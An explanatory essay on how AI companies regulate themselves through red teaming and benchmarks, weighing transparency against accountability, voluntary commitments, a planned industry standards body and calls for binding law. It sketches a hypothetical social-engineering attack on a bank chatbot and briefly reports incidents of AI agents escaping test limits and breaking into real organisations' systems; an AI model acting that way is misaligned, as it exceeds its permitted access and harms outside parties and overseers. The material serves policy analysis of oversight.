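# Industry Self-Regulation of AI Through Red Teaming and Benchmarking Standards

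## Red teaming, benchmarks and the difference between transparency and accountability

Industry self-regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI companies write their own safety rules, test their own models and decide how much of the results to publish. It took its present form in 2023, when several frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, made voluntary promises to the White House. Testing was the first of those promises. Companies mostly test by red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points, or by benchmarking, in which the system is scored on a fixed set of tasks. How far such testing can hold a developer to account depends on what each method can show, who wrote the rule behind it, and whether anyone outside the company can act on a bad result.

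### Two kinds of test

Red teaming is a structured attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that the developer can fix the weakness or report it. The practice began in military war games and spread to cybersecurity before AI companies adopted it. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, hardly anyone in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or security. Within a year, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

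A hypothetical bank wants to launch a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their accounts, and it gives five testers two weeks to make the chatbot reveal a stranger's balance. Plain requests fail. On the eighth day, one tester poses as a widow settling her husband's estate, writes in Portuguese and uploads a forged death certificate, and the chatbot reveals the balance. Nobody at the bank had thought of that combination, so no checklist would have included it. The bank can now fix this flaw, but it still does not know how often the chatbot leaks account information in ordinary use, or whether a rival's chatbot is any safer, because another five testers would have tried other things.

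A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems or track one over time. Suppose, again hypothetically, that the bank writes 200 requests for other people's account details and sends them all to both its own chatbot and a competing product. The bank's chatbot refuses 196, or 98 per cent, and the competitor refuses 180, or 90 per cent. The bank can compare the two figures and repeat the test after every update. But if none of the 200 requests comes with a forged death certificate, the bank can't tell from the 98 per cent how its chatbot would respond to the widow.

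The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses hundreds of automated questions to gauge a model's capabilities quickly, and brings in specialists on particular threats for long, scenario-based red teaming. It warns that neither method certifies a model as safe. Red teams often attack the whole product, including the software around the model, while many benchmarks test only the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a paper by Microsoft staff, describes their own red teaming as testing whole products in this way.

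Red teaming and benchmarks can also give different results for the same safeguard. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get language models to say harmful things. Earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that showing a model sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant worked well as a safeguard. Against live attackers, models shown these conversations were not significantly harder to break than models without them. Among models that Anthropic had trained further on human ratings, larger ones were harder to attack. Red-team results also depend on the attackers. In this experiment, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced some 80 per cent of the attacks, and the researchers let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

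Either kind of test can miss a real weakness. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated tries or extra training. If the bank's testers had stopped after a week, they would have reported no weakness. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists full elicitation among the commitments companies commonly make in their policies.

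Neither method has a settled standard. The US standards agency NIST took comments on draft benchmark guidance until the end of March 2026, and wrote in the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), another evaluation guide, excludes red teaming from its scope. The meaning of "red teaming" is also unsettled, so a company that promises it without specifics commits itself to rather little. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed industry cases and research papers and concluded that red teaming is useful as an umbrella idea, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

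### Who writes the rule, who checks and who punishes

Companies, the state or some mixture of the two can set the rules for red teaming and benchmark tests. The easiest way to distinguish the labels for these arrangements is to ask who does which job.

| | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The companies, or a body they control | The companies, their body, or an assessor they choose | The companies or their body, if anyone |
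| Co-regulation | A private body with powers, approval or supervision from the state, or the state itself | The private body, the state, or both | The private body, the state, or both |
| Binding regulation | A legislature or public authority | A public authority, sometimes with the help of auditors | A public authority or a court |

Outside checkers can appear in any row. A third-party assessor is a tester or auditor from outside the company whose model or practices it examines. An audit is an independent check of whether the company's claims are true and meet a stated standard. A company that voluntarily hires an auditor is still regulating itself, because the state is not involved.

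Official names can mislead. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, is formally a "self-regulatory organisation", but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, so it is an example of co-regulation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is binding regulation because the legislature wrote the duties and the state enforces them. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the act a year after its passage and expect California's implementation choices to matter well beyond the state.

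The 2023 commitments belong in the first row because no agency gained the power to check compliance or punish breaches. The White House coordinated them, as OpenAI noted when it published them, but government involvement does not by itself move a promise to another row.

### The 2023 commitments and what followed

The July 2023 text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight commitments. In the first, companies promise "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for misuse, societal risks and national security. A list of hazards follows:

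- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting software flaws
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

In the sixth commitment, companies promise to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, including the safety evaluations they ran, the model's important limitations and "the results of adversarial testing". They need to include evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The text names nobody else to decide what is responsible, so the company decides.

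The text does not specify how many testers or hours are needed, what qualifies someone as one of the "independent domain experts" on whom companies should draw, or what result would stop a release. It does not use the word "benchmark". In the fourth commitment, companies promise bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses, but not a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and within set rules.

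The July commitments are ambiguous about which models they cover. They apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every later flagship model. If the frontier moves with each release, they cover only models that surpass all existing ones, and a company that catches up with its rivals has no obligations. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the version of September 2023, avoids this ambiguity by comparing each new model with the same company's best existing one. The September wording is looser in other places. Companies are to consider the listed hazards "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the commitments on red teaming and information sharing are now subject to privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations.

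The companies intended these promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called the July set "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations".

The next steps were mostly further voluntary commitments. On 26 July 2023 the industry introduced the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose early members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to identify best practices and support work on standards. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced commitments by 16 companies, including China's Zhipu.ai; the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. Each also promised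 to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had such frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, without government oversight, to launch by early 2027.

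### Transparency and accountability

The Seoul signatories committed to being "accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely. In the full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, this means developing and reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and assigning people and resources to that work. The clause allows a company's own employees to be the ones who hold it accountable.

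In public administration research, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this view, transparency is a precondition because a forum needs information, but it is not enough because it "does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum". Bovens also requires the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes one, though some scholars consider reporting and debate sufficient. Without that possibility, he argues, there is only "non-committal provision of information".

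Bovens had European public institutions in mind, and the definition needs some adjustment before it fits an AI developer. Four conditions cover the ground:

1. **A known rule.** Outsiders can read in advance what the company has to do. Bovens's definition has no separate item for this. It comes from the political scientist Olsen, whom *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes as including "normative standards for assessing conduct" in the concept. Without a standard, a judge has only an opinion to offer.
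2. **Visible evidence.** Someone outside the company can see what it did and found. This is transparency, and it is one condition of the four.
3. **A judge who is not the company.** A person or body outside the company can question the evidence and find against it. An internal safety board may do useful work, but it does not meet this condition.
4. **A consequence.** A finding against the company can cost it something.

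The invented bank would be transparent if it published a page stating that five testers spent two weeks on the chatbot, found one leak and repaired it. To be accountable, it would need a rule set in advance, such as a ban on launching any chatbot with a known leak. It would also need somebody else with access to the testers' logs, and a penalty for launching anyway. The White House commitments supply a loose rule and some visible evidence, but they name neither a judge nor a penalty. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the safety frameworks that followed at five leading developers as having "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

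The fourth condition is the hardest to apply, because a consequence need not be a fine. Bovens also counts bad publicity and a ruined career. The body that judges the conduct need not impose the penalty itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. An assessor with no powers can therefore still be part of a working accountability arrangement if somebody else will act on its findings. Bovens gives the example of Dutch and British school inspectors, who published their reports on the internet. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, but local principals increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. This supports disclosure as a source of pressure, but it is weaker support for companies' own safety reports, because the inspectors, not the schools, wrote the reports.

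Self-regulation can in principle pass all four parts. Professional bodies set codes that bind their members, and in medicine a disciplinary tribunal can call an individual physician to account for an error. Even if the judges come from the same profession, the physician does not judge their own case. An industry body could do the same for AI developers if it could rule against the companies that founded it and impose serious penalties on them. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described the planned body in late September, when its enforcement powers were still undefined.

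## The case for letting the industry write and run the rules

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September 2026 grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published that July. His essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes companies in a commercial and geopolitical race in which technical advances outpace anyone's understanding of them. Hassabis argues that testing therefore has to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", and he wants the industry to pay for most of it and help design it. His plan also included federal oversight, which the companies later dropped.

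### Hassabis's proposal, step by step

Hassabis took FINRA, the supervised brokers' regulator, as the model. Independent technical experts and open-source developers would sit on the new body's board. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis went further and envisaged a majority of independent members, among them winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Companies would supply most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. The process would run roughly as follows:

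1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. Any model that reaches the threshold counts as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer releases it openly. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups or universities, are exempt.
2. The body encourages developers of frontier-class models to publish technical details, protect their own systems against intruders, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research.
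3. Each developer voluntarily shares a new model with the body up to 30 days before release.
4. The body tests the model for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help where national security is at stake. Further tests look for deception and for attempts to get round safety guardrails.
5. After release, the developer and the body work together on any critical weakness that comes to light.
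6. Once the assessment has proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass it before anyone may deploy it in the United States.

The words "up to" in the third step set a maximum, so a developer that hands over its model two days before launch still complies with the text. Two days would have been too short in the earlier example of the bank's chatbot, where the testers found the leak only on their eighth day. Fortune (2026) reported the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule.

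In the first step, benchmark scores determine which companies face any testing at all. A developer could in principle avoid testing by letting its model score just below the threshold, and it might only need to make a weak effort to draw out the model's capabilities. Hassabis expects developers to want the frontier label, which he told Axios would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". That seems right for a company that sells its model as one of the best in the world, but it's less convincing once a failed test can keep the model off the American market.

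The sixth step would also require the government to give the private body's verdicts legal force, because the body can't close a national market by itself. In the terms used earlier, this makes Hassabis's proposal co-regulation that begins with voluntary testing.

### How the plan lost its federal overseer

At first the government seemed interested. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after the essay appeared that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing. Fortune described the idea as politically astute, because the Trump administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing regime and Hassabis was offering a voluntary start paid for by the industry. Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

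The federal part then stalled. According to Stan, a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The companies had meanwhile begun talking to each other. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* dates these talks to before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the joint work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

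The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The founders had considered several well-known people for chief executive and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. By early December there was no public report that it had opened, or that the founders had decided what it could do to members that broke its rules.

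Without a federal overseer, the Authority is self-regulation in the strict sense. It also has no stated way to carry out the last step of Hassabis's plan, keeping models that fail a test off the market. The founders could partly make up for this by contract, for example by agreeing to pay penalties or accept expulsion, but nothing public shows that they intend to.

The same three companies were early members of the Frontier Model Forum, which in 2023 offered its members a common definition of red teaming as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The definition covers what to look for, but each company still decides how long to look and what finding should stop a release. The Authority would go further by setting standards and deciding who is fit to audit against them.

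Companies outside the planned Authority have also made promises. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that President Trump hosted the major American AI companies on 29 September 2026, and that six of them signed voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, and takes it as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Outside the industry, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open.

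The Joint Commitment at least sets deadlines. A White House task force expects the companies to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with third-party evaluators by 31 December 2026. Internal controls and independent committees to review compliance are due by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

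### Expertise and access

The most common argument for industry rules is that the people who understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. Even ARI, an American advocacy group that opposes self-written rules and wants mandatory standards, agrees that "deep technical expertise is housed within frontier labs" and that it should inform federal rules. Three former officials and policy specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations expect any new body's scarcest resource to be people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way. Without such people, rule-writers could easily require a test that measures nothing or miss the capability that matters.

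The companies also hold the models. Outside evaluators get access when a company chooses to give it, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, as the same article describes. An industry body might get early access more easily, because its members would worry less about leaks to competitors or a regulator's reaction.

These are good reasons to involve developers in drafting a testing standard, but weaker reasons to let them set the standard or decide who has passed, since an engineer can explain how a test works without grading the results. The companies are partly responsible for the shortage of access, and they could end it without running the rules.

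Under Hassabis's plan, the dependence on company expertise would be temporary. The first evaluations would come out of consultation with the companies, but the body would later build "held-out" tests, which developers have not seen. These would guard against overfitting, where a model does well on a particular test without having the general ability or safety the test is meant to measure. If the hypothetical bank's supplier had seen all 200 requests for other people's account details, it could train the chatbot to refuse those 200 and score 100 per cent without making it any more likely to refuse a new one.

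### Speed

Industry rules can also change faster than statutes. Hassabis suggests updating the evaluations perhaps every quarter at first, and replacing outdated or saturated benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes them. If a statute named that benchmark, companies would have to keep running it until the legislature amended the law.

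In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei also contrasts AI's "lightning pace" with legislation that "moves very slowly", and refers to "a slow and rickety policy apparatus". But Amodei concludes that governments should start on binding rules at once, so slow legislation can be used to argue for either side. A legislature can write a general duty to test and leave the choice of tests to an agency or a standards organisation. The slow pace of legislation is therefore a good reason to keep the details of benchmarks out of statutes, but it doesn't settle who should write those details.

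The events of June 2026 are also an argument for predictable rules. The US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight through an export-control order. According to Axios, the company then negotiated for two and a half weeks to release them, with no established rules or procedure. The process was quick, but Anthropic had no way of knowing in advance what it had to do. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". A published testing standard would have given both sides something to work from. An industry body could publish one, but so could a government agency.

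### Reach across borders

A statute applies only in the country that passed it, while a frontier developer usually offers the same model in many countries. A single industry code could spare the developer from facing a different test in each one. Companies in different countries can easily make the same voluntary promises, as companies from several continents did in the Seoul commitments of 2024. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the developers to accept the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten that followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The principles include a promise of systems that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", but LaCasse found it unclear whether they bind anyone.

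Hassabis hopes that a body founded in the United States would give other countries a starting point for shared standards. The need for access to the American market would eventually press Chinese developers to comply as much as Californian ones. But that pressure depends on the US government's control over its market. The Authority as planned in September would not have that control, so it would reach only the companies that agreed to join.

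According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo are also likely to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead wants international rules to come through a US-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

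### A shared reputation

Companies also have a selfish reason to police each other's testing. If one developer's model helps someone carry out a serious attack, the public may lose trust in all of them, and a frightened government may restrict the careful companies along with the careless one. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that after the September meeting at the White House, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

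Some evidence suggests that developers share each other's fate. After the government froze Anthropic's models, OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners, hoping to avoid the same treatment. But the threat came from the state, and OpenAI responded by changing its own launch rather than by disciplining a competitor.

A common standard could also ease the pressure on developers to rush. A developer that spends an extra month on red teaming may lose customers to one that doesn't, but if all of them have to wait, none is put at a disadvantage. Hassabis would even let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI also called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

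All of this depends on which companies join. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). If Meta stayed outside the Authority and released its own model, a member might hesitate to delay one for safety reasons.

Smaller companies have the opposite worry, that the largest developers will use the rules against them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails. His complaint, as quoted in The Straits Times, is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Hassabis's exemption for weaker models addresses part of this, but a company about to cross the threshold would still face rules written by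 established competitors.

The largest developers do not have to write private standards alone. ANSI, which accredits American standards bodies, published a notice, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), inviting industry, government, universities and civil society to draft a framework for frontier AI together. That process would still draw on the developers' knowledge.

### Self-regulation as a first stage

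Several supporters of industry rules expect them to become binding. The White House described its 2023 commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and Hassabis's plan also moves from voluntary to binding rules. The argument is that a voluntary period lets testers find out which methods work before legislators write any of them into law. If a test for help with biological weapons keeps raising false alarms, an industry body can drop it within months. A legislature could then adopt the tests that remain. The Joint Commitment may follow the same course, since Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

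The weak point in Hassabis's version is the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. Testing becomes compulsory once the protocol is "effective and robust", but Hassabis doesn't say who would decide this or by when. If a body funded by the companies made the decision, they could keep testing voluntary for as long as it suited them. A legal deadline, or an outside authority with the power to decide, would solve this problem.

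Amodei thinks the time for the first stage has already passed. Anthropic is one of the three companies behind the planned Authority, yet in June 2026 Amodei wrote that the risks "are clearly here" and called for a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. According to Axios, Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews, while Amodei wants a federal agency that has the power from its first day to block a model's release.

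## The case that only binding law creates accountability

Amodei supports both a federal agency and an industry standards body. Other critics think voluntary rules can't hold an AI company to account, because the company can decline any rule, judge or penalty it dislikes. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates argued for legislation on NBC's *Meet the Press* in September 2026. He said that safeguards have to be mandatory and would burden the industry somewhat without slowing it much, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *比尔·盖茨呼吁美国立法监管AI开发* (2026). Geo News' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026) quotes Gates as wanting "law enforcement and the politicians" involved. Former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised industry self-policing that month at a conference in Amsterdam, Stan reported.

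Gates added that nobody thinks self-regulation is enough, which overstates how widely people agree. Two days after the interview aired, six companies signed the voluntary Joint Commitment at the White House.

### Who a voluntary rule binds

Voluntary commitments bind only the companies that make them. According to an article in Lawfare, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum has no statutory authority and can't compel anyone to join. xAI signed the Joint Commitment, so companies evidently choose which codes to accept.

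A developer's agreement to voluntary testing doesn't guarantee access to its models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to let the UK's AISI test models before release. The following year, Computer Weekly described MPs' concern about press reports that AISI could not get access to some of them. The minister Kanishka Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers by October 2025. This shows that voluntary access can produce a lot of testing, but not how many models AISI asked for and never received, or how many it saw only after release.

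British critics have since asked for legal powers. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The same month, news broke that OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that incident.

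### Why the careful company loses

Competition gives even a well-meaning company a reason to cut its testing. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to test a new model thoroughly. Testing leaves a laboratory 3 units worse off because of the staff, computing power and delay involved. Each laboratory that tests also gives both of them 2 units of public trust, because customers and governments tend to judge the industry as a whole.

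| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A skips** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both test, each receives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only A tests, A receives 2 − 3 = −1, while B receives 2 units of trust without testing.

If B tests, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. If B skips, A gets 0 by skipping and −1 by testing. A therefore does better by 1 unit if it skips, whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both skip and get 0, although they would each get 1 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Adding laboratories increases the benefit of everyone testing, but each laboratory still does better by 1 unit if it skips. If ten laboratories all test, each gains 20 − 3 = 17, but any one of them could get 18 by skipping.

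A penalty can change the choice. Suppose an authority fines a laboratory F for skipping and discovers the omission with probability q, so that a laboratory that skips expects to lose q × F. If B tests, A now compares 2 − qF from skipping with 1 from testing. If B skips, A compares −qF with −1. In both cases testing is the better choice when

q × F > 1.

An authority that catches half of all omissions needs a fine above 2. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 10, and if it catches one in a hundred, 100. Even a severe penalty therefore achieves little when the authority can rarely find out what a company did.

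The same arithmetic would apply if an industry body imposed the fine by contract, but a member may be able to leave. If leaving costs a laboratory less than 1 unit, it does better to leave and skip testing than to stay and test, however large the contractual fine. A company can escape a national law only by giving up the market where the law applies, which usually costs far more. This is probably the best reason to think the penalty has to come from law.

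The model also leaves out several things that could keep laboratories testing without a fine:

- **Repeated dealings.** Laboratories release models year after year, so B could respond to one omission by never testing again. A would then gain 1 unit once and lose 1 in every later round. Testing pays for A if each round matters to it at least half as much as the one before. B still has to find out that A skipped, and a laboratory that expects the next release to decide the race may care little about later rounds.
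- **Liability.** A laboratory may test because it fears paying damages. But liability is itself a form of law, and in Britain developers have "far too much freedom" to pass it on to the businesses that use their systems, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).
- **Customers who pay for safety.** The hypothetical bank might pay extra for a thoroughly tested chatbot. If that brought the supplier more than 1 unit, the supplier would test without any threat. The bank would need some way to tell thorough testing from a good brochure.

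The numbers are invented, so the model shows how voluntary testing can fail, not that it must. Laboratory leaders do describe their own position in similar terms. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 several of them said publicly that AI capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. The paper's summary is that each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others. The leaders' statements deserve some caution, since a company can blame its competitors for a choice it would have made anyway.

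### Companies choose what outsiders see

The chance of discovery, q, depends on evidence that the companies mostly hold. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. To their credit, both companies told the public, but an outside authority without access to those transcripts could hardly have found the cases.

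Companies can also limit what an outside evaluator publishes. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, told the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some redactions protect trade secrets or security, but without a rule on what a company may withhold, readers can't tell those from redactions that only spare it embarrassment.

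*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had already listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Six closely match the four conditions of accountability set out earlier.

| Gap in the British framework | Missing condition |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | A known rule |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Visible evidence |
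| No proof of safety before release | Visible evidence |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Visible evidence |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A judge who is not the company |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A consequence |

The other four concern a developer's internal use and containment of models, releases that nobody can reverse, liability, and protection for whistleblowers.

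Access and verification are easy to confuse, but a company could grant either and refuse the other. If a regulator had access to the hypothetical bank's chatbot, the regulator's own testers could try the forged death certificate. To verify the bank's claim that five testers had spent two weeks on the chatbot and found one leak, the regulator would need those testers' logs.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". Authority matters most in these cases, because a developer will probably hold back a model that it and AISI both consider too dangerous. AISI is not a regulator, so the developer decides when they disagree.

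The MPs suggest combining five approaches, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention, and do not expect a single statute to close all ten gaps. They also acknowledge that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Twelve days after the committee published its findings, Burnham announced four principles, which he called the start of a conversation. They include transparency and checks by independent experts, who might work inside the laboratories.

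### Financial crises and the risk of delay

The planned Standards Authority is modelled on FINRA, so critics have looked closely at the history of financial regulation. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, Graham Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role within a larger system but cannot replace public oversight. Steele focuses on who decides when and how companies deploy AI models, and worries that policymakers will lock in an arrangement that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. An industry body that maintained benchmarks under a public regulator would fit the narrow role, but one with the final say on whether its own members' models were safe to release would not.

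From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission ran a voluntary programme to supervise the parent companies of the largest American investment banks. In 2008, after Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had collapsed, the commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and said that voluntary regulation did not work. Many other things went wrong that year, so the case can't show that compulsory supervision would have saved the banks. The Standards Authority, as its founders planned it in September, would be just as optional and would lack the public supervisor that those banks had.

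In finance, good risk management inside each firm can still miss risks that run through the whole system, according to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, which describes self-regulation as "required, but insufficient". According to the article, hardly any attempts at self-regulation in technology have succeeded, though Japan's gaming industry may be an exception.

Critics also fear that an industry body will delay legislation. Lawmakers considering a bill may decide to wait for the new body's first results, and the companies can then ask for more time to improve the body. In *Fear Itself*, also for the Roosevelt Institute, Elizabeth Wilkins (2026) adds that companies can use "safety" to protect themselves from competitors. She wants public oversight that includes workers and civil society.

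American events since 2023 are consistent with the argument that self-regulation delays binding law, but they don't prove it. The first promises companies made to the White House were meant to last only until regulation arrived, and three years later the White House accepted another set. But the companies are not solely to blame, since the founders of the Standards Authority had first wanted federal oversight.

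Voluntary arrangements have sometimes led to law. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and later became binding by statute. They examined fifty older control mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the production line, and found that almost all began when one party adopted a single rule without waiting for the rest. The list covers mechanisms that took hold and leaves out voluntary efforts that failed, so it is only modest evidence that an AI standards body would grow into something stronger.

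### Rules for everyone need a democratic source

Even an honest and competent industry body would face the objection that it has no right to decide how much risk other people should bear. The hypothetical bank's chatbot refused 98 per cent of improper requests. Engineers can measure that rate, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to judge whether it is good enough, because the people harmed by the other 2 per cent are the customers whose balances leak. The stakes are much higher when a developer decides how much help with biological weapons is tolerable. Most of the people at risk are not its customers, and they have no vote on its board.

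Self-regulation lacks what political theorists call legitimacy and non-domination. Legitimacy requires reasons that the people bound by a decision can assess and could accept. Non-domination requires that nobody hold unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives, so those affected need a practical way to challenge a decision and have it overturned. Rost (2026) applies both tests to AI governance in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and treats the laboratories' voluntary commitments as the rules that actually operate for the most capable systems. The British MPs reach a similar position on more practical grounds, writing that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

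This objection applies much more strongly to a standard's thresholds than to its testing methods. The public has a much better claim to a say in what score should stop a release than in how many times a tester should repeat a benchmark question. A legislature could therefore leave the methods to specialists and set the thresholds itself or through an agency that answers to it.

Government action can also lack legitimacy. The freeze of Anthropic's models in June 2026 followed no published rule, so the democratic argument supports published law more than it supports official discretion. The argument also does not extend to people in other countries, who are affected by American models but cannot vote for Congress.

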